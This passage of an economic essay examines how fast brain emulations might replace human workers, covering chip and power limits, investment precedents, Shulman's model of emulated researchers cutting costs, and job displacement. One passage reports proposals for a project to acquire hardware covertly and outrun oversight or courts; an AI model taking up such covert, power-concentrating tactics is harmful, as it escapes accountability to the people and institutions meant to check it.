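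After that, the industry would need more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It could probably build faster in Taiwan, where it has experienced contractors, but a new factory also needs specialised machines from a few suppliers with waiting lists.

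Electricity is the harder limit. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. A 100-chip emulation would therefore draw about 110 kilowatts. At a typical industrial price, that electricity would cost around $10 an hour, a small share of the $200 an hour the worker earns. But 34 million such emulations would draw about 3,800 gigawatts, more than all the world's power stations now supply on average.

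More efficient chips would reduce the power needed. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while its electrical capacity tripled, so each watt did about a third more computing every year. If that continued for the 4.6 years it would take to match the American workforce at 2.5-fold annual growth, the emulations would need about 1,000 gigawatts, still roughly double the average electricity use of the United States. Emulations that ran on ten chips each would need about 200 gigawatts after two years.

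Forecasters expect the stock of computing to grow much more slowly than 2.5-fold a year. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and that the International Energy Agency finds power production and distribution barely keeping up with AI data centres. If electricity for AI only doubles by 2030 and computing per watt rises by a third every year, the stock of computing will grow about sixfold in four years, compared with 39-fold at the faster rate. A sixfold increase would give about 300 million chips, enough for 3 million of the 100-chip emulations, or 9 per cent of the American workforce.

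Demand from emulations could exceed that forecast, since their owners could pay far more for power than most customers do. The electrical capacity of the largest data center has already been doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Owners could also build their own power stations. But any new power supply would need turbines and transformers, whose manufacturers face the same decision about expansion as the chipmakers do.

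Emulations might eventually do much of this work themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that industrial output could double every few years or even months once robots are building factories that make more robots. It predicts a fairly gradual start, because people would have to build the first capable robots, and manufacturers were making only about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. An emulated engineer thinking at several times human speed could plan a chip factory in a few weeks of calendar time, but this wouldn't shorten physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

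### How large have investment surges been?

The AI boom is the closest precedent for building this hardware. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of gross world product and 3 per cent of American GDP. The biggest spenders have been increasing their budgets by about 70 per cent a year, and this spending now takes most of their operating profits. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that such growth will last beyond 2026. It also calculates that if the leading AI companies came to use most of the world's computing, expanding it fourfold a year would require spending to more than double every year, which would be possible only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster. Expanding the hardware for emulations would face much the same constraint.

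Countries have devoted larger shares of their income to a single purpose before. During Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, spending on railways peaked at about 7 per cent of national income. Even with investment on that scale, the network took seven years to triple, from roughly 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had authorised, partly because the money ran out when share prices fell.

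The American economy moved faster in the Second World War. Military spending rose from about 2 per cent of GDP in 1940 to about 40 per cent in 1944. Annual aircraft production rose from about 19,000 in 1941 to 96,000 in 1944, or about 70 per cent a year. Existing industries converted quickly, but new plants took time even with almost unlimited money. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber factory in the spring of 1941 and did not reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944.

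For AI hardware to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending on it would have to match the railway mania by 2029, as a share of world output. By 2030 it would have to be well above that, though still below the level of a world war. Private investors might spend on the scale of the railway mania if emulations were clearly profitable. There is little historical reason to think they would spend much more without a government directing them, and the war economy relied on rationing, price controls and a ban on making new cars.

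### Would the surge wait for break-even?

Miller thought that investment would start much earlier. In "Billion Dollar Bots", a contribution to the 2008 debate, he imagined a group with $300 million to spend on hardware. The group would do better to rent than to buy, because a demonstration might take only a thousand hours. Miller estimated that the money would rent about $3 billion worth of computers for that long. At today's prices, it would rent 150,000 H100s, which would cost $3.9 billion to buy. That is over seven times as many H100s as an emulation requires on the central estimate.

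The resulting emulation might think at a tenth of human speed and be useless as a worker. Miller expected firms and rich individuals to pay for it anyway, for the prestige and a place in the history books. Once it existed, everybody would expect emulations to become cheap eventually, because computing keeps getting cheaper. People would start acting on that expectation years before emulations dominated the economy. Miller suspected that governments would spend trillions on projects like the Manhattan Project, with the United States and China each afraid the other would win.

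Hanson objected that Miller was assuming people would see themselves as in a total war, when there might be no race to win. This is a good objection to the trillions Miller expects from governments, but private investors don't need a war to invest if they expect a profit. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled within a year, long before AI could do most jobs. This example makes Miller's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because ChatGPT soon had hundreds of millions of users, whereas an emulation that cost $40,000 an hour would have almost no customers.

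Early investors would waste money by stockpiling chips. If the cost of computing halves every 2.5 years, a chip bought five years before break-even will compete with new ones that do the same work for a quarter of the price. Brain scans, cell models, power stations and chip factory buildings keep their value better, and they also take the longest to produce. A project that started building a factory and a power station five years before break-even could have both running when the first emulations went on sale, so the longest delays would come before the changeover.

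## Could emulated researchers make emulation cheaper within months?

So far, human engineers have brought down the cost of emulation, but once emulations are cheap enough, they could do this work themselves. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (November 2008), Carl Shulman, a researcher who has been an associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that costs might then fall extremely fast.

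The argument depends on when emulations become cheaper than people at one job, designing emulations. Until then, the project has to hire people, who are scarce and need time to learn its methods. Afterwards, it can run another copy of an engineer it has already scanned for less than a new employee's salary. A fast copy can learn an unfamiliar field sooner than the project could recruit a specialist, and the project can then duplicate the trained copy many times. Hardware then limits the research, rather than the supply of experts.

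Shulman adds that a few thousand human researchers must still be making good progress at this point, because they have only just cut the cost of emulation to the level of a wage. A far larger workforce should make faster progress, even if the easiest improvements have already been made. Each further cut in cost also lets the same hardware run more emulated engineers.

### Shulman's model

Let *s* be the research done so far on the design of emulations, in researcher-years. Let *h* be the project's hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project has *h* × *e* researchers at work, so

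ds/dt = h·e(s).

In the short run *h* stays fixed, while *e* rises with *s* as the researchers find savings.

Shulman left the form of e(s) open. A simple choice is to make *e* proportional to s^a, where *a* measures how strongly efficiency responds to research. Doubling efficiency then takes twice the stock of research if *a* is 1, and four times the stock if *a* is 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/a − 1) times as long as the one before.

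Progress therefore slows down if *a* is below 1, and efficiency doubles at regular intervals if *a* is exactly 1. If *a* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The model then reaches infinite efficiency in a finite time, so it must stop being accurate before that point.

Suppose the project has used 10,000 researcher-years by the time its first emulated engineer breaks even, and that *a* is 0.5. Efficiency doubles when the total reaches 40,000, after another 30,000 researcher-years. If the project starts with enough hardware for a million researchers, the same hardware can run two million by the time efficiency has doubled, and this first doubling takes about a week. The next takes 120,000 researcher-years from a workforce averaging three million, or about two weeks, and the one after that takes about four weeks. If the project starts with hardware for only 1,000 researchers,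 the first doubling takes 20 years.

| *a* | First three doublings, hardware for 1 million | First three doublings, hardware for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7, 15 and 29 days | 20, 40 and 80 years |
| 1 | 2.5 days each | 7 years each |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9 days | 4.1, 3.3 and 2.6 years |

In this version of the model, extra hardware shortens every doubling by the same factor. It can't turn slowing progress into a runaway, although Shulman wrote that ten times as much hardware could turn a crawl into "an immediate explosion". For the changeover, the size of that factor matters more than whether progress runs away. If hardware costs halved every 2.5 years, the running cost would take eight years to fall from $200 an hour to $20. Even with *a* at 0.5, a million researchers would find that tenfold saving in about two months. A thousand would need 180 years, so their work would add little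 to the savings from better hardware.

The starting stock of 10,000 researcher-years is a guess, and every time in the table is proportional to it. If earlier work in neuroscience and chip programming counts, the stock might be 100,000, and each of those times would be ten times as long. The value of 0.5 may be too pessimistic, though. It implies that 2,000 human researchers would need 15 years to double efficiency, which hardly fits Shulman's premise that people are still making good progress.

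### What a million researchers would cost

At break-even, emulated engineers are no cheaper than human ones, so a project with a fixed budget can buy no more research than before. It gains only if it can spend much more, because it can then add engineers without having to find people to hire.

At $200 an hour and 1,800 hours a year, the work of a million emulated researchers would cost $360 billion a year. About 200,000 emulations running around the clock could do that work. If each needs 100 chips, together they would occupy about 20 million H100s, or two-fifths of all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026. No company could easily supply that much hardware, but a state might take over the project and supply it.

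A company with the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run emulations that did the work of 83,000 full-time researchers, at a cost of about $30 billion a year. With *a* at 0.5, the first doubling would take three months and the tenfold saving a little over two years. Reaching the tenfold saving would cost about $65 billion in total at either scale, because the company would rent less hardware for longer.

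An AI that did not copy a brain could supply far more researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers could produce as much text as roughly 20 million researchers would need for their work, with an uncertainty of about tenfold in either direction. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. Emulations that had only just broken even would therefore bring a much smaller jump in workforce than people expect from automated AI research.

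Shulman also suggested ways to get the hardware without attracting attention. Fast emulations could write music, games and books to sell online, or the project could quietly ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for time on their server farms. These methods might support a thousand researchers, who would cost $360 million a year, but a project probably couldn't raise $30 billion a year this way without being noticed.

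### Tests, duplicated work and experiments

More researchers may not always get more done, although the model assumes they do. An engineer who simplifies an emulation has to check that it stays sane and keeps its skills, and some faults take a long time to appear. An emulation with a slightly wrong learning rule might pass a week of tests and then forget how to do its job within a year.

At five times human speed, a subjective year takes 73 days. The project can test thousands of versions at once, but extra hardware doesn't shorten a test that lasts a subjective year. If each round of tests leads to a 30 per cent saving, cutting the cost to a tenth takes seven rounds, or 17 months. Testing for only a subjective month would reduce the total to six weeks, at the risk of selling workers who later broke down.

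Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the time needed to go once around such a feedback loop its generation time. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't run away to infinity unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. For emulations, the generation time can't fall below the subjective period that engineers want to test, divided by the speed of the emulation. That makes a true runaway unlikely, but several quick doublings are still possible. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion either, though he takes the possibility seriously.

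Large teams also duplicate one another's work. Shulman's model gives a million people working for one year the same output as a thousand people working for a thousand years. Chan and colleagues use a more general equation, common in the economics of innovation. With *N* for the number of researchers and a constant *c*, it becomes

de/dt = c·N^λ·e^(1−β).

Here λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, this is Shulman's model with *a* equal to 1/β. For other values, the ratio λ/β replaces *a*, and progress speeds up only if the ratio is above 1.

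If λ is 0.5, a million researchers work only 32 times as fast as a thousand, instead of a thousand times as fast. If the ratio also stays at 0.5 and a thousand researchers are as productive as before, the first doubling with hardware for a million researchers then takes six months instead of a week.

The emulations under test also take up hardware. If each researcher needs one to experiment on, the project can run only half as many researchers. Experiments could be a worse problem for AI companies, whose largest models keep growing. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software progress can't keep accelerating if experiments need proportionally more computing. An emulation project is always trying to reproduce the same human mind, so reducing the computing an emulation needs also reduces the computing needed for the next test. In this respect, Shulman's argument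 works better for emulations than for AI in general.

Some savings would depend on facts about living tissue, such as which chemicals in a synapse a model can leave out. Emulated researchers could plan the experiments and analyse the results quickly, but living neurons would still change at their usual speed. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process speeds up and the rest doesn't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. A project that spent a tenth of its time waiting for tissue would face the same limit, however many researchers it had.

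### Would the leading project pull away?

In his published debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected the leading project to be only about a year ahead. He could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought most rivals would already be using a similar method. He also thought that different projects might be the first to make an emulation, the first to sell one, and the first to make them really cheap.

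Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because Engelbart's tools only helped engineers, while an emulation could replace one. If Engelbart could have copied the team a thousand times, the copies would have been a large community of builders and users.

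The two sides also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson expected information to leak between projects, as it had between farmers and between industrial firms. Shulman replied that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months or longer. He added that a project could scan people chosen for their loyalty and regularly restart their copies from saved versions, before their loyalties could change. Hanson doubted that copies would cooperate so well, and pointed out that twins fight.

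The value of a year's lead would depend on how many researchers the leader could emulate. In the example with *a* at 0.5, a leader with hardware for a million researchers would make its emulations 51 times as efficient in a year. At OpenAI's scale, the gain would be fivefold. With hardware for a thousand researchers, it would be 5 per cent, and a rival could easily catch up.

Hanson's main objection was opportunity cost, the income a project gives up by using its emulations instead of selling their labor. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50 an hour to run and could earn $200 an hour working for others. If the project keeps the engineer for its own research, it gives up the $200, so its research is no cheaper than anyone else's. Selling emulations would make the leading project rich, but other rich firms can pay for research too. Hanson added that if buying from yourself at cost were a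 great advantage, firms would merge to supply one another, yet conglomerates usually do better when they break up.

Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its emulations "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage compounds. Shulman argued that only the leader knows how to make cheap emulations, so it gets far more research for its money than its rivals. If it sold the technology, it would probably lose control of the design, and competition would eliminate most of its profits.

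Hanson's point is right for the first few thousand engineers, provided the leader can rent them out without giving away the design. It is weaker for the millionth, because nobody would pay $200 an hour for a million extra engineers. The price would fall towards the $50 running cost, so the leader would give up very little by keeping them for itself.

If Miller is right about capital markets, a promising rival could borrow as much as it needed, but the leader would keep its cost advantage. A rival without a cheap emulation would still have to hire people at $200 an hour, so each dollar would buy a quarter as much research as the leader's, and it would soon run out of qualified people to hire. Shulman also thought a borrower that succeeded completely might be too powerful for any court to make it repay its loans.

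When a project starts selling emulations matters more for the changeover than which project makes the savings. Shulman thought a leader would profit by first improving its emulations in secret. The first ones on sale might then cost $20 an hour instead of $200, and a large share of occupations in rich countries would pass break-even on the same day. Hanson expected that no one would wait, because the revenue would be too tempting. If rivals are only a year behind, a leader that waits too long could lose much of the market, so a delay of a few months seems more likely than one of several years.

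### Do returns to research diminish too quickly?

After *The Age of Em* appeared, Hanson argued that adding researchers increases useful innovation much less than proportionally. In some cases economists have measured, progress seems to grow roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. Countries that spend more on research do not grow much faster, as they should if the increase were proportional. He added that most innovation does not come from formal research.

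He was writing about emulations that try to invent other forms of AI. His evidence about whole countries is less relevant to a single engineering project, where researchers would make nearly all the improvements. The square root is more relevant because it is the case where λ equals 0.5.

Ideas also get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new US-approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind each improvement grew 18-fold.

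Shulman draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures for chips. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he noted that computing per dollar rose about a millionfold while research effort rose 18-fold, which is 20 doublings of output for a little over four doublings of effort. If the computers had been doing the research themselves, each doubling of output would have doubled the research effort, enough for several more doublings. The arithmetic is sound, but the figures describe hardware, and new chips have to be manufactured before they can help. Shulman himself says that a software improvement can take effect at once on every existing chip.

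For software, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) provides the closest match to *a*. Tadepalli compares how fast AI models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance with how fast AI companies' staff grows. Efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

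In Tadepalli's model, AI progress can run away only if the efficiency ratio exceeds 1 and AI learns to do new research tasks fast enough that people don't hold it back. Emulated researchers would meet the second condition from the start, at least for work on a computer, because they could do whatever the people they were copied from could do. The main uncertainty for them is the efficiency ratio, which exceeds 1 in 56 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent.

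Other estimates fall on both sides of 1. A 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues found a ratio of 0.83 for computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls that study the most detailed at the time, and says that runaway growth is plausible but the evidence is inconclusive. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues more confidently that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and Tadepalli gives its range as 1 to 4. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill got higher central estimates for computer vision and language models, but warned that their measures of research effort and progress were poor.

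The table shows how long a project the size of OpenAI, which could run 83,000 emulated researchers at break-even, would take to cut the cost of emulation tenfold at each of these ratios. The starting stock of research is the same as before. In the last column, λ is 0.5, and a thousand researchers start with the same productivity as in the previous column.

| Basis | Ratio | No duplicated work | Square root of researchers |
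|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.5 | 2.2 years | 9.5 years |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 5 months | 3.4 years |
| Running cost of AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 3 months | 2.3 years |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 2 months | 1.8 years |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1 month | 1 year |

Economists have concentrated on whether the ratio is above 1, because that determines whether progress can keep accelerating. But a tenfold saving takes only 3.3 doublings, too few for the acceleration to make much difference. Raising the ratio from 0.83 to 1.26 roughly halves the time needed for that saving, whereas duplicated work makes it take about eight to twelve times as long for the ratios measured from real software.

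The same uncertainty affects Chan and colleagues' forecast that fully automated AI research would speed up progress tenfold within about 1.5 years. They set λ at 1.40 by averaging Ho and Whitfill's results. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe of a field where people already duplicate one another's work. If λ were 0.5 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 3.7 years.

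There are also reasons to think the ratio would be lower for emulations than for AI. Chan and colleagues note that the historical estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more hardware. AI developers can also replace a design entirely, while an emulation's engineers have to preserve a particular person's memories and skills. The engineers could run out of things to cut before they reached a tenfold saving, because an emulation still needs memory to store the brain's synapses. The equations don't include any such lower limit on cost.

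Shulman's argument still holds in a weaker form. Copying engineers would remove a limit on research, and a company with enough hardware could plausibly cut the running cost tenfold in one to four years, if that much saving is possible. To do it within months, a project would need to avoid most duplicated work, keep its tests short, and spend tens of billions of dollars a year on hardware. A tenfold saving in software would then let the same chips run ten times as many emulations, giving the project far more workers to sell before anyone built another factory.

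## How quickly could employers replace people once emulations were cheaper?

An employer who could rent an emulated accountant for less than a human one would still have to get any legally required permission, give the emulation access to the books, and decide what to do with the current accountant. In his 2008 scenario, Hanson thought regulatory approval, marketing and reorganisation might take "months or years". Few workplace technologies have spread in months, but emulations might, because they would arrive already trained and could fill jobs designed for people.

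### One training for every copy

An employer would need to train an emulation only once before copying it, so even long training would add little to the price of each copy. Suppose an emulation studies a profession for five subjective years, at 2,000 hours a year, and costs $50 per subjective hour to run. At five times human speed, the training would take one calendar year. It would cost $500,000, or $500 per copy if the employer made a thousand copies.

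In Hanson and Yudkowsky's published debate, Shulman imagined an emulation that studied for a hundred years in eight hours and then split into a million copies. Studying that fast would require running at about 110,000 times human speed, but the first emulations would probably run at one to five times human speed. At first, copying would therefore save far more time than fast study.

Employers could also copy whole teams, which would let a customer replace a department in one step. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Patel argues that a firm could duplicate teams that already work well together, with their judgement and unwritten knowledge intact. The essay is about AI, and Patel is only 25 per cent sure that it is roughly right, but this point suits emulations well because the members of an emulated team would remember having worked together. Hanson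 (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, also expects employers to copy teams, partly so that the members keep their friends.

Hanson gives a more general reason to expect a fast handover in his Overcoming Bias post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. An old technology lasts a long time if the new one's advantage varies a lot from place to place. People still walk, although cars are faster, because cars are of little use for short trips. Asphalt, by contrast, is better than gravel on nearly every busy road. Ordinary software varies widely in what it can do, so it takes over mental work gradually. Hanson calls emulations an "all-or-nothing tech" that closely substitutes for people, and expects them to displace nearly everyone over a short period.

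The same contrast appears in the debate about AI. A map of that debate by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists four reasons why AI might need more than ten years to do many work tasks reliably: brittleness, difficulty learning on the job, unusual cases and friction inside organisations. A good emulation would handle the first three about as well as the person it copied. Organisational friction would remain, and it differs greatly between workplaces. Hanson's argument therefore holds better for emulations' abilities than for the workplaces they would join.

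### How one person could fill a profession

In an Extropy essay, Hanson (1994) uses the example of a contract lawyer to show how few people would have to agree to be copied. Emulated lawyers who are willing to be copied keep making copies until the wage falls to about the lowest that any of them will accept.

Most emulated lawyers might find this repugnant and refuse, but a few willing ones would be enough to bring wages down, provided they were too many to agree among themselves to keep pay high. Many of the earlier lawyers would lose their work, even though the total number of lawyers would have risen.

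Emulations could replace a whole profession using a small share of the world's AI chips. Suppose 100,000 people practise contract law at $200 an hour, and emulations will work for as little as $50, which just covers their running cost. If doubling the supply of legal work halves its price, the wage falls to $50 when four times as much work is being done. If no human will work for that, emulations have to do the work of 400,000 full-time lawyers, which would take about 82,000 emulations running round the clock. At $2 per chip-hour, each would need 25 H100s, for a total of about two million, or 4 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026. A hardware shortage could therefore keep emulations from replacing most workers for years, yet still let them replace the workers in any one profession.

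Hanson expects copies of one person to do worse in trades that need a variety of ideas. He thinks their uniformity could be an advantage in contract law, because it would help them build a reputation. A client who had tried one copy for a month would know a good deal about all the others. Uniformity would also make some buyers cautious, since a mistake one copy tended to make would probably turn up in every contract.

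### Learning the job at human speed

Emulations would learn quickly from books, but Hanson notes that most people learn most of their job by watching and working with colleagues. At first, nearly all of an emulation's colleagues would be human, so if a new claims handler at an insurance company needs six months beside experienced staff, the first emulated handler may need almost as long.

A large insurer would have to teach an emulation each job only once, because it could then copy the experienced emulation into every similar post. Each small firm would have to teach its own copy, but thousands of firms could do so at the same time. Learning might therefore add six months to the changeover rather than decades. The weak point is that the teachers would have little reason to train their replacements well.

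Working at human speed could also make emulations much more expensive, because an emulation occupies the same memory however fast it thinks. If an emulation costs $200 per clock hour and can run at five times human speed, an hour of thought costs $40 at full speed. But if it spends the day in meetings with people and waiting for their replies, its employer may get only one useful hour from each clock hour, at the full $200. The running cost would have to halve another 2.3 times to bring that back to $40, which would take nearly six years at 2.5 years per halving. The emulation could avoid some of this waste by serving several offices in turn, if their work could wait.

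This obstacle would shrink as emulations became more common. Hanson expects groups of emulations to settle on faster speeds once they make up more of the economy. In a team that worked at five times human speed, any remaining human would slow everyone else down, so keeping that person would cost the employer far more than their salary. Replacement could therefore speed up once a workplace was mostly emulated.

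Physical processes also run at their usual speed, and many jobs need a body. Hanson thought that janitors would keep their jobs for longer than programmers. In the 2012 talk he guessed that emulations might do about 80 per cent of their work at virtual desks and 20 per cent in physical bodies, but he was describing a mature emulation economy, and many of today's jobs are physical. Even if manufacturers made a hundred times the 10,000 or so humanoid robots a year mentioned earlier, they would add only a million a year, and the American labour force is 165 million.

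An audience member at that talk asked whether such rapid change might tear the system apart. Hanson replied that growth can go only as fast as people and organisations can handle. He assumed they would find ways to adapt, and said he would otherwise have to predict slower growth. Because his forecast that an emulation economy could double every month or week depends on that assumption, it is not evidence that offices could reorganise that fast.

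### Gradual inside firms, sudden between them

An employer can mix emulations with human staff, or a new firm can employ only emulations and take the employer's customers. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper about AI from Google DeepMind, finds that these two routes lead to very different patterns of job loss.

In their model, a firm's output per worker depends on competence, or skill at the tasks themselves, and on coordination, or how well its members work together as the firm grows. If the average coordination score is *c*, the best size for a firm in their main example is

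1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1 workers.

That is six workers when *c* is 0.75 and about eleven when it is 0.85. As *c* approaches 1, the limit on size disappears. The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but help others work together. Firms can also run any number of copies of one AI for 1 unit each, and in the two cases below no human will work for less than 1 unit.

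In the first case, the AI coordinates almost as well as the human coordinators, with a score of 0.96, and the firm already employs both people and AI. As the AI's skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4, the firm gradually replaces its human specialists. Their number falls from 4.58 (the model allows fractions) to zero when that skill reaches about 3.30.

In the second case, the AI's task skill stays at 4 while its coordination score rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the score reaches about 0.85, when firms that use only AI become cheaper than firms that employ only people. The human firms then disappear, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

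How replacement happens depends on whether people and machines are more productive together. If they coordinate equally well and are good at different tasks, mixed firms do best, and replacement is gradual. If they have the same task skills but one side coordinates better, separate firms do best, and human firms survive until machine firms undercut them.

Emulations seem closer to the second pattern, though this is an inference, because the paper is about AI in general. An emulated lawyer has the same skills as a human lawyer, so a firm gains little from employing both. A copied team working at five times human speed would probably coordinate much better internally than with people who take a day to answer a message. Once a new law firm could run on emulations alone, it could avoid human-paced offices altogether, and its human rivals might lose their clients before they finished reorganising.

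In the first few years, however, employers might replace people gradually. If only lawyers and programmers had been scanned, firms would still need human salespeople, nurses and managers. Emulations and people would then have complementary skills, which favours firms that use both. Imas and colleagues find that as AI gets better at coordinating, unemployment can rise slowly at first and then jump. With emulations, the jump might come once they could fill every role that a firm in a given industry needs.

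The model also implies that pay could fall well before jobs disappear. When equally productive human and machine firms operate side by side, the human wage in the model equals the cost of a machine or the least that people will accept, whichever is higher. Suppose that lawyers earn $200 an hour and none would work for less than $40. As the cost of running an emulation fell from $200 to $40 an hour, the lawyers would keep their jobs but their pay would fall by the same amount. If the cost fell below $40, they would all leave. Real lawyers differ in how little they would accept, so they would leave more gradually.

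"Sudden" in this model means that a small improvement in the machines causes a large loss of jobs. The model does not estimate how long that loss would take, because it compares finished outcomes and leaves out the time a new firm needs to win customers. Imas and colleagues stress that their results are scenarios rather than forecasts, and they say regulation and rigid supply contracts, among other things, could stop a giant AI firm from forming.

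### Could emulations start work before anyone approved them?

In reply to "months or years", Shulman argued that some sales need no approval or reorganisation. An existing company could sell emulations' books, music and games online without saying who made them, and the emulations could talk to paying customers by internet telephone. Buyers in any country could use these services while the emulations stayed in one secure place.

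This answers Hanson about the first sales. It is much less informative about the changeover, because worldwide sales of games, books and recorded music come to only a few hundred billion dollars a year, while American wages alone come to well over $10 trillion. Online tutoring, programming and bookkeeping would widen the market considerably. But a hospital cannot hire an anonymous surgeon, and a lawyer can appear for a client in court only if the court recognises them. Licensing authorities would have to decide whether a copy of a qualified lawyer was also qualified, and who would pay if it gave bad advice.

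The law would also have to decide what legal status emulations have. Hanson suggested that cheap machine workers might be illegal and undocumented, the legal slaves of their owners, or free but liable to eviction if they could not pay the rent on their hardware, or to repossession if they could not repay their debts. He thought that his economic conclusions would be much the same in each case, but the speed of adoption would probably differ. A large company might hesitate to fill its offices with workers who could be declared free the following year, or whom its customers regarded as slaves.

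Hanson argued that cheap machine workers would be so valuable that banning them would create a large black market unless the ban was harshly enforced worldwide. That would hold for emulations that ran on a few chips, but one that needed a hundred H100s would draw about 110 kilowatts, roughly as much as 90 American homes, and thousands of them would fill a data centre that inspectors could easily find. A government could probably enforce a ban at home during the early years, but it would have more trouble stopping its citizens from buying an emulation's work from abroad.

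Shulman thought it absurd to expect governments to stand aside, and doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave emulations in private hands. Hanson saw emulations as one more way to produce things at lower cost, which firms and nations would adopt because it was profitable. Nationalisation could speed up or slow down the replacement of human workers. A state that owned the emulations could exempt them from licensing and put them to work in its own offices first, or it could keep them out of ordinary jobs for years.

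### The people who lose their jobs

Fast replacement would also strain the systems that help people find new work. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this for AI by comparing two paths that end with the same amount of automation. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one.

In both cases, AI eventually takes over 35 per cent of all labour tasks. Displaced workers have to retrain or otherwise adjust before moving to a part of the economy that AI has not automated. This takes about nine and a half months on average when there is no queue, but at most 2.6 per cent of the workforce can do it each year. When more people than that lose their jobs, the queue grows, and some give up and leave the labour force for good, for example by retiring or claiming disability benefits.

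| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10 to 90 per cent of final adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Workforce displaced per year at the peak | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| The same people as a share of the whole workforce | 2.5% | 8.2% |
| Displaced workers who leave if retraining capacity is half as large | 24.4% | 45.3% |

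In a labour force of 165 million, the difference between the two paths is about nine million people. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path is worth its costs only if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2 per cent. The threshold rises to 12.0 per cent if the calculation counts only market output and leaves out the value of free time to people who stop working.

The 8 per cent on the slow path comes from an American survey of displaced workers, and Levy Yeyati adjusted the model to match it. The retraining capacity is an assumption, set equal to the highest number of people displaced in any year on the slow path. Levy Yeyati says nobody has measured the true figure. The result is good evidence that speed matters when retraining is scarce, but weaker evidence about how many people would leave.

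The effects of emulations would probably be worse than those in the model. If they took over 90 per cent of existing tasks along the fast path, more than a fifth of the workforce would lose their jobs in the peak year, over eight times the assumed capacity. In the model, displaced workers can also move into a separate part of the economy. But an emulation could learn the same new trade as a displaced accountant, and its owner could then copy it into every vacancy. Retraining would help mainly in jobs that needed a human body, or where customers insisted on a person.

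Levy Yeyati finds that employers may automate too early from society's point of view, because each additional person they displace lengthens the queue for everyone else. At the peak of the slow path, each additional displacement costs other displaced workers the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Governments therefore have an economic reason to slow replacement, and they would also face political pressure from millions of unemployed voters. Hanson himself expected strong opposition, since people already object to competition from foreign workers.

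He warned that a delay could make the transition more sudden, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. Suppose a country bans emulations when one costs $200 an hour to run, and lifts the ban five years later. If the cost halves every 2.5 years, it will have fallen to $50 by then. Emulations would become cheaper than workers in every occupation that pays between $50 and $200 an hour on the day the ban ends, instead of gradually over the five years.

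Hanson preferred to tax uploads and their copies and give the money to the people who lost out. How much this would slow replacement depends on the kind of tax. A tax equal to the running cost would double the price of an emulation and so delay every break-even date by 2.5 years, the time the cost takes to halve. A flat tax of $20 an hour would delay the replacement of a $200-an-hour lawyer by only about five months, but it would keep emulations out of every job that paid less than $20 an hour, however cheap they became.

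## How long did earlier changeovers take?

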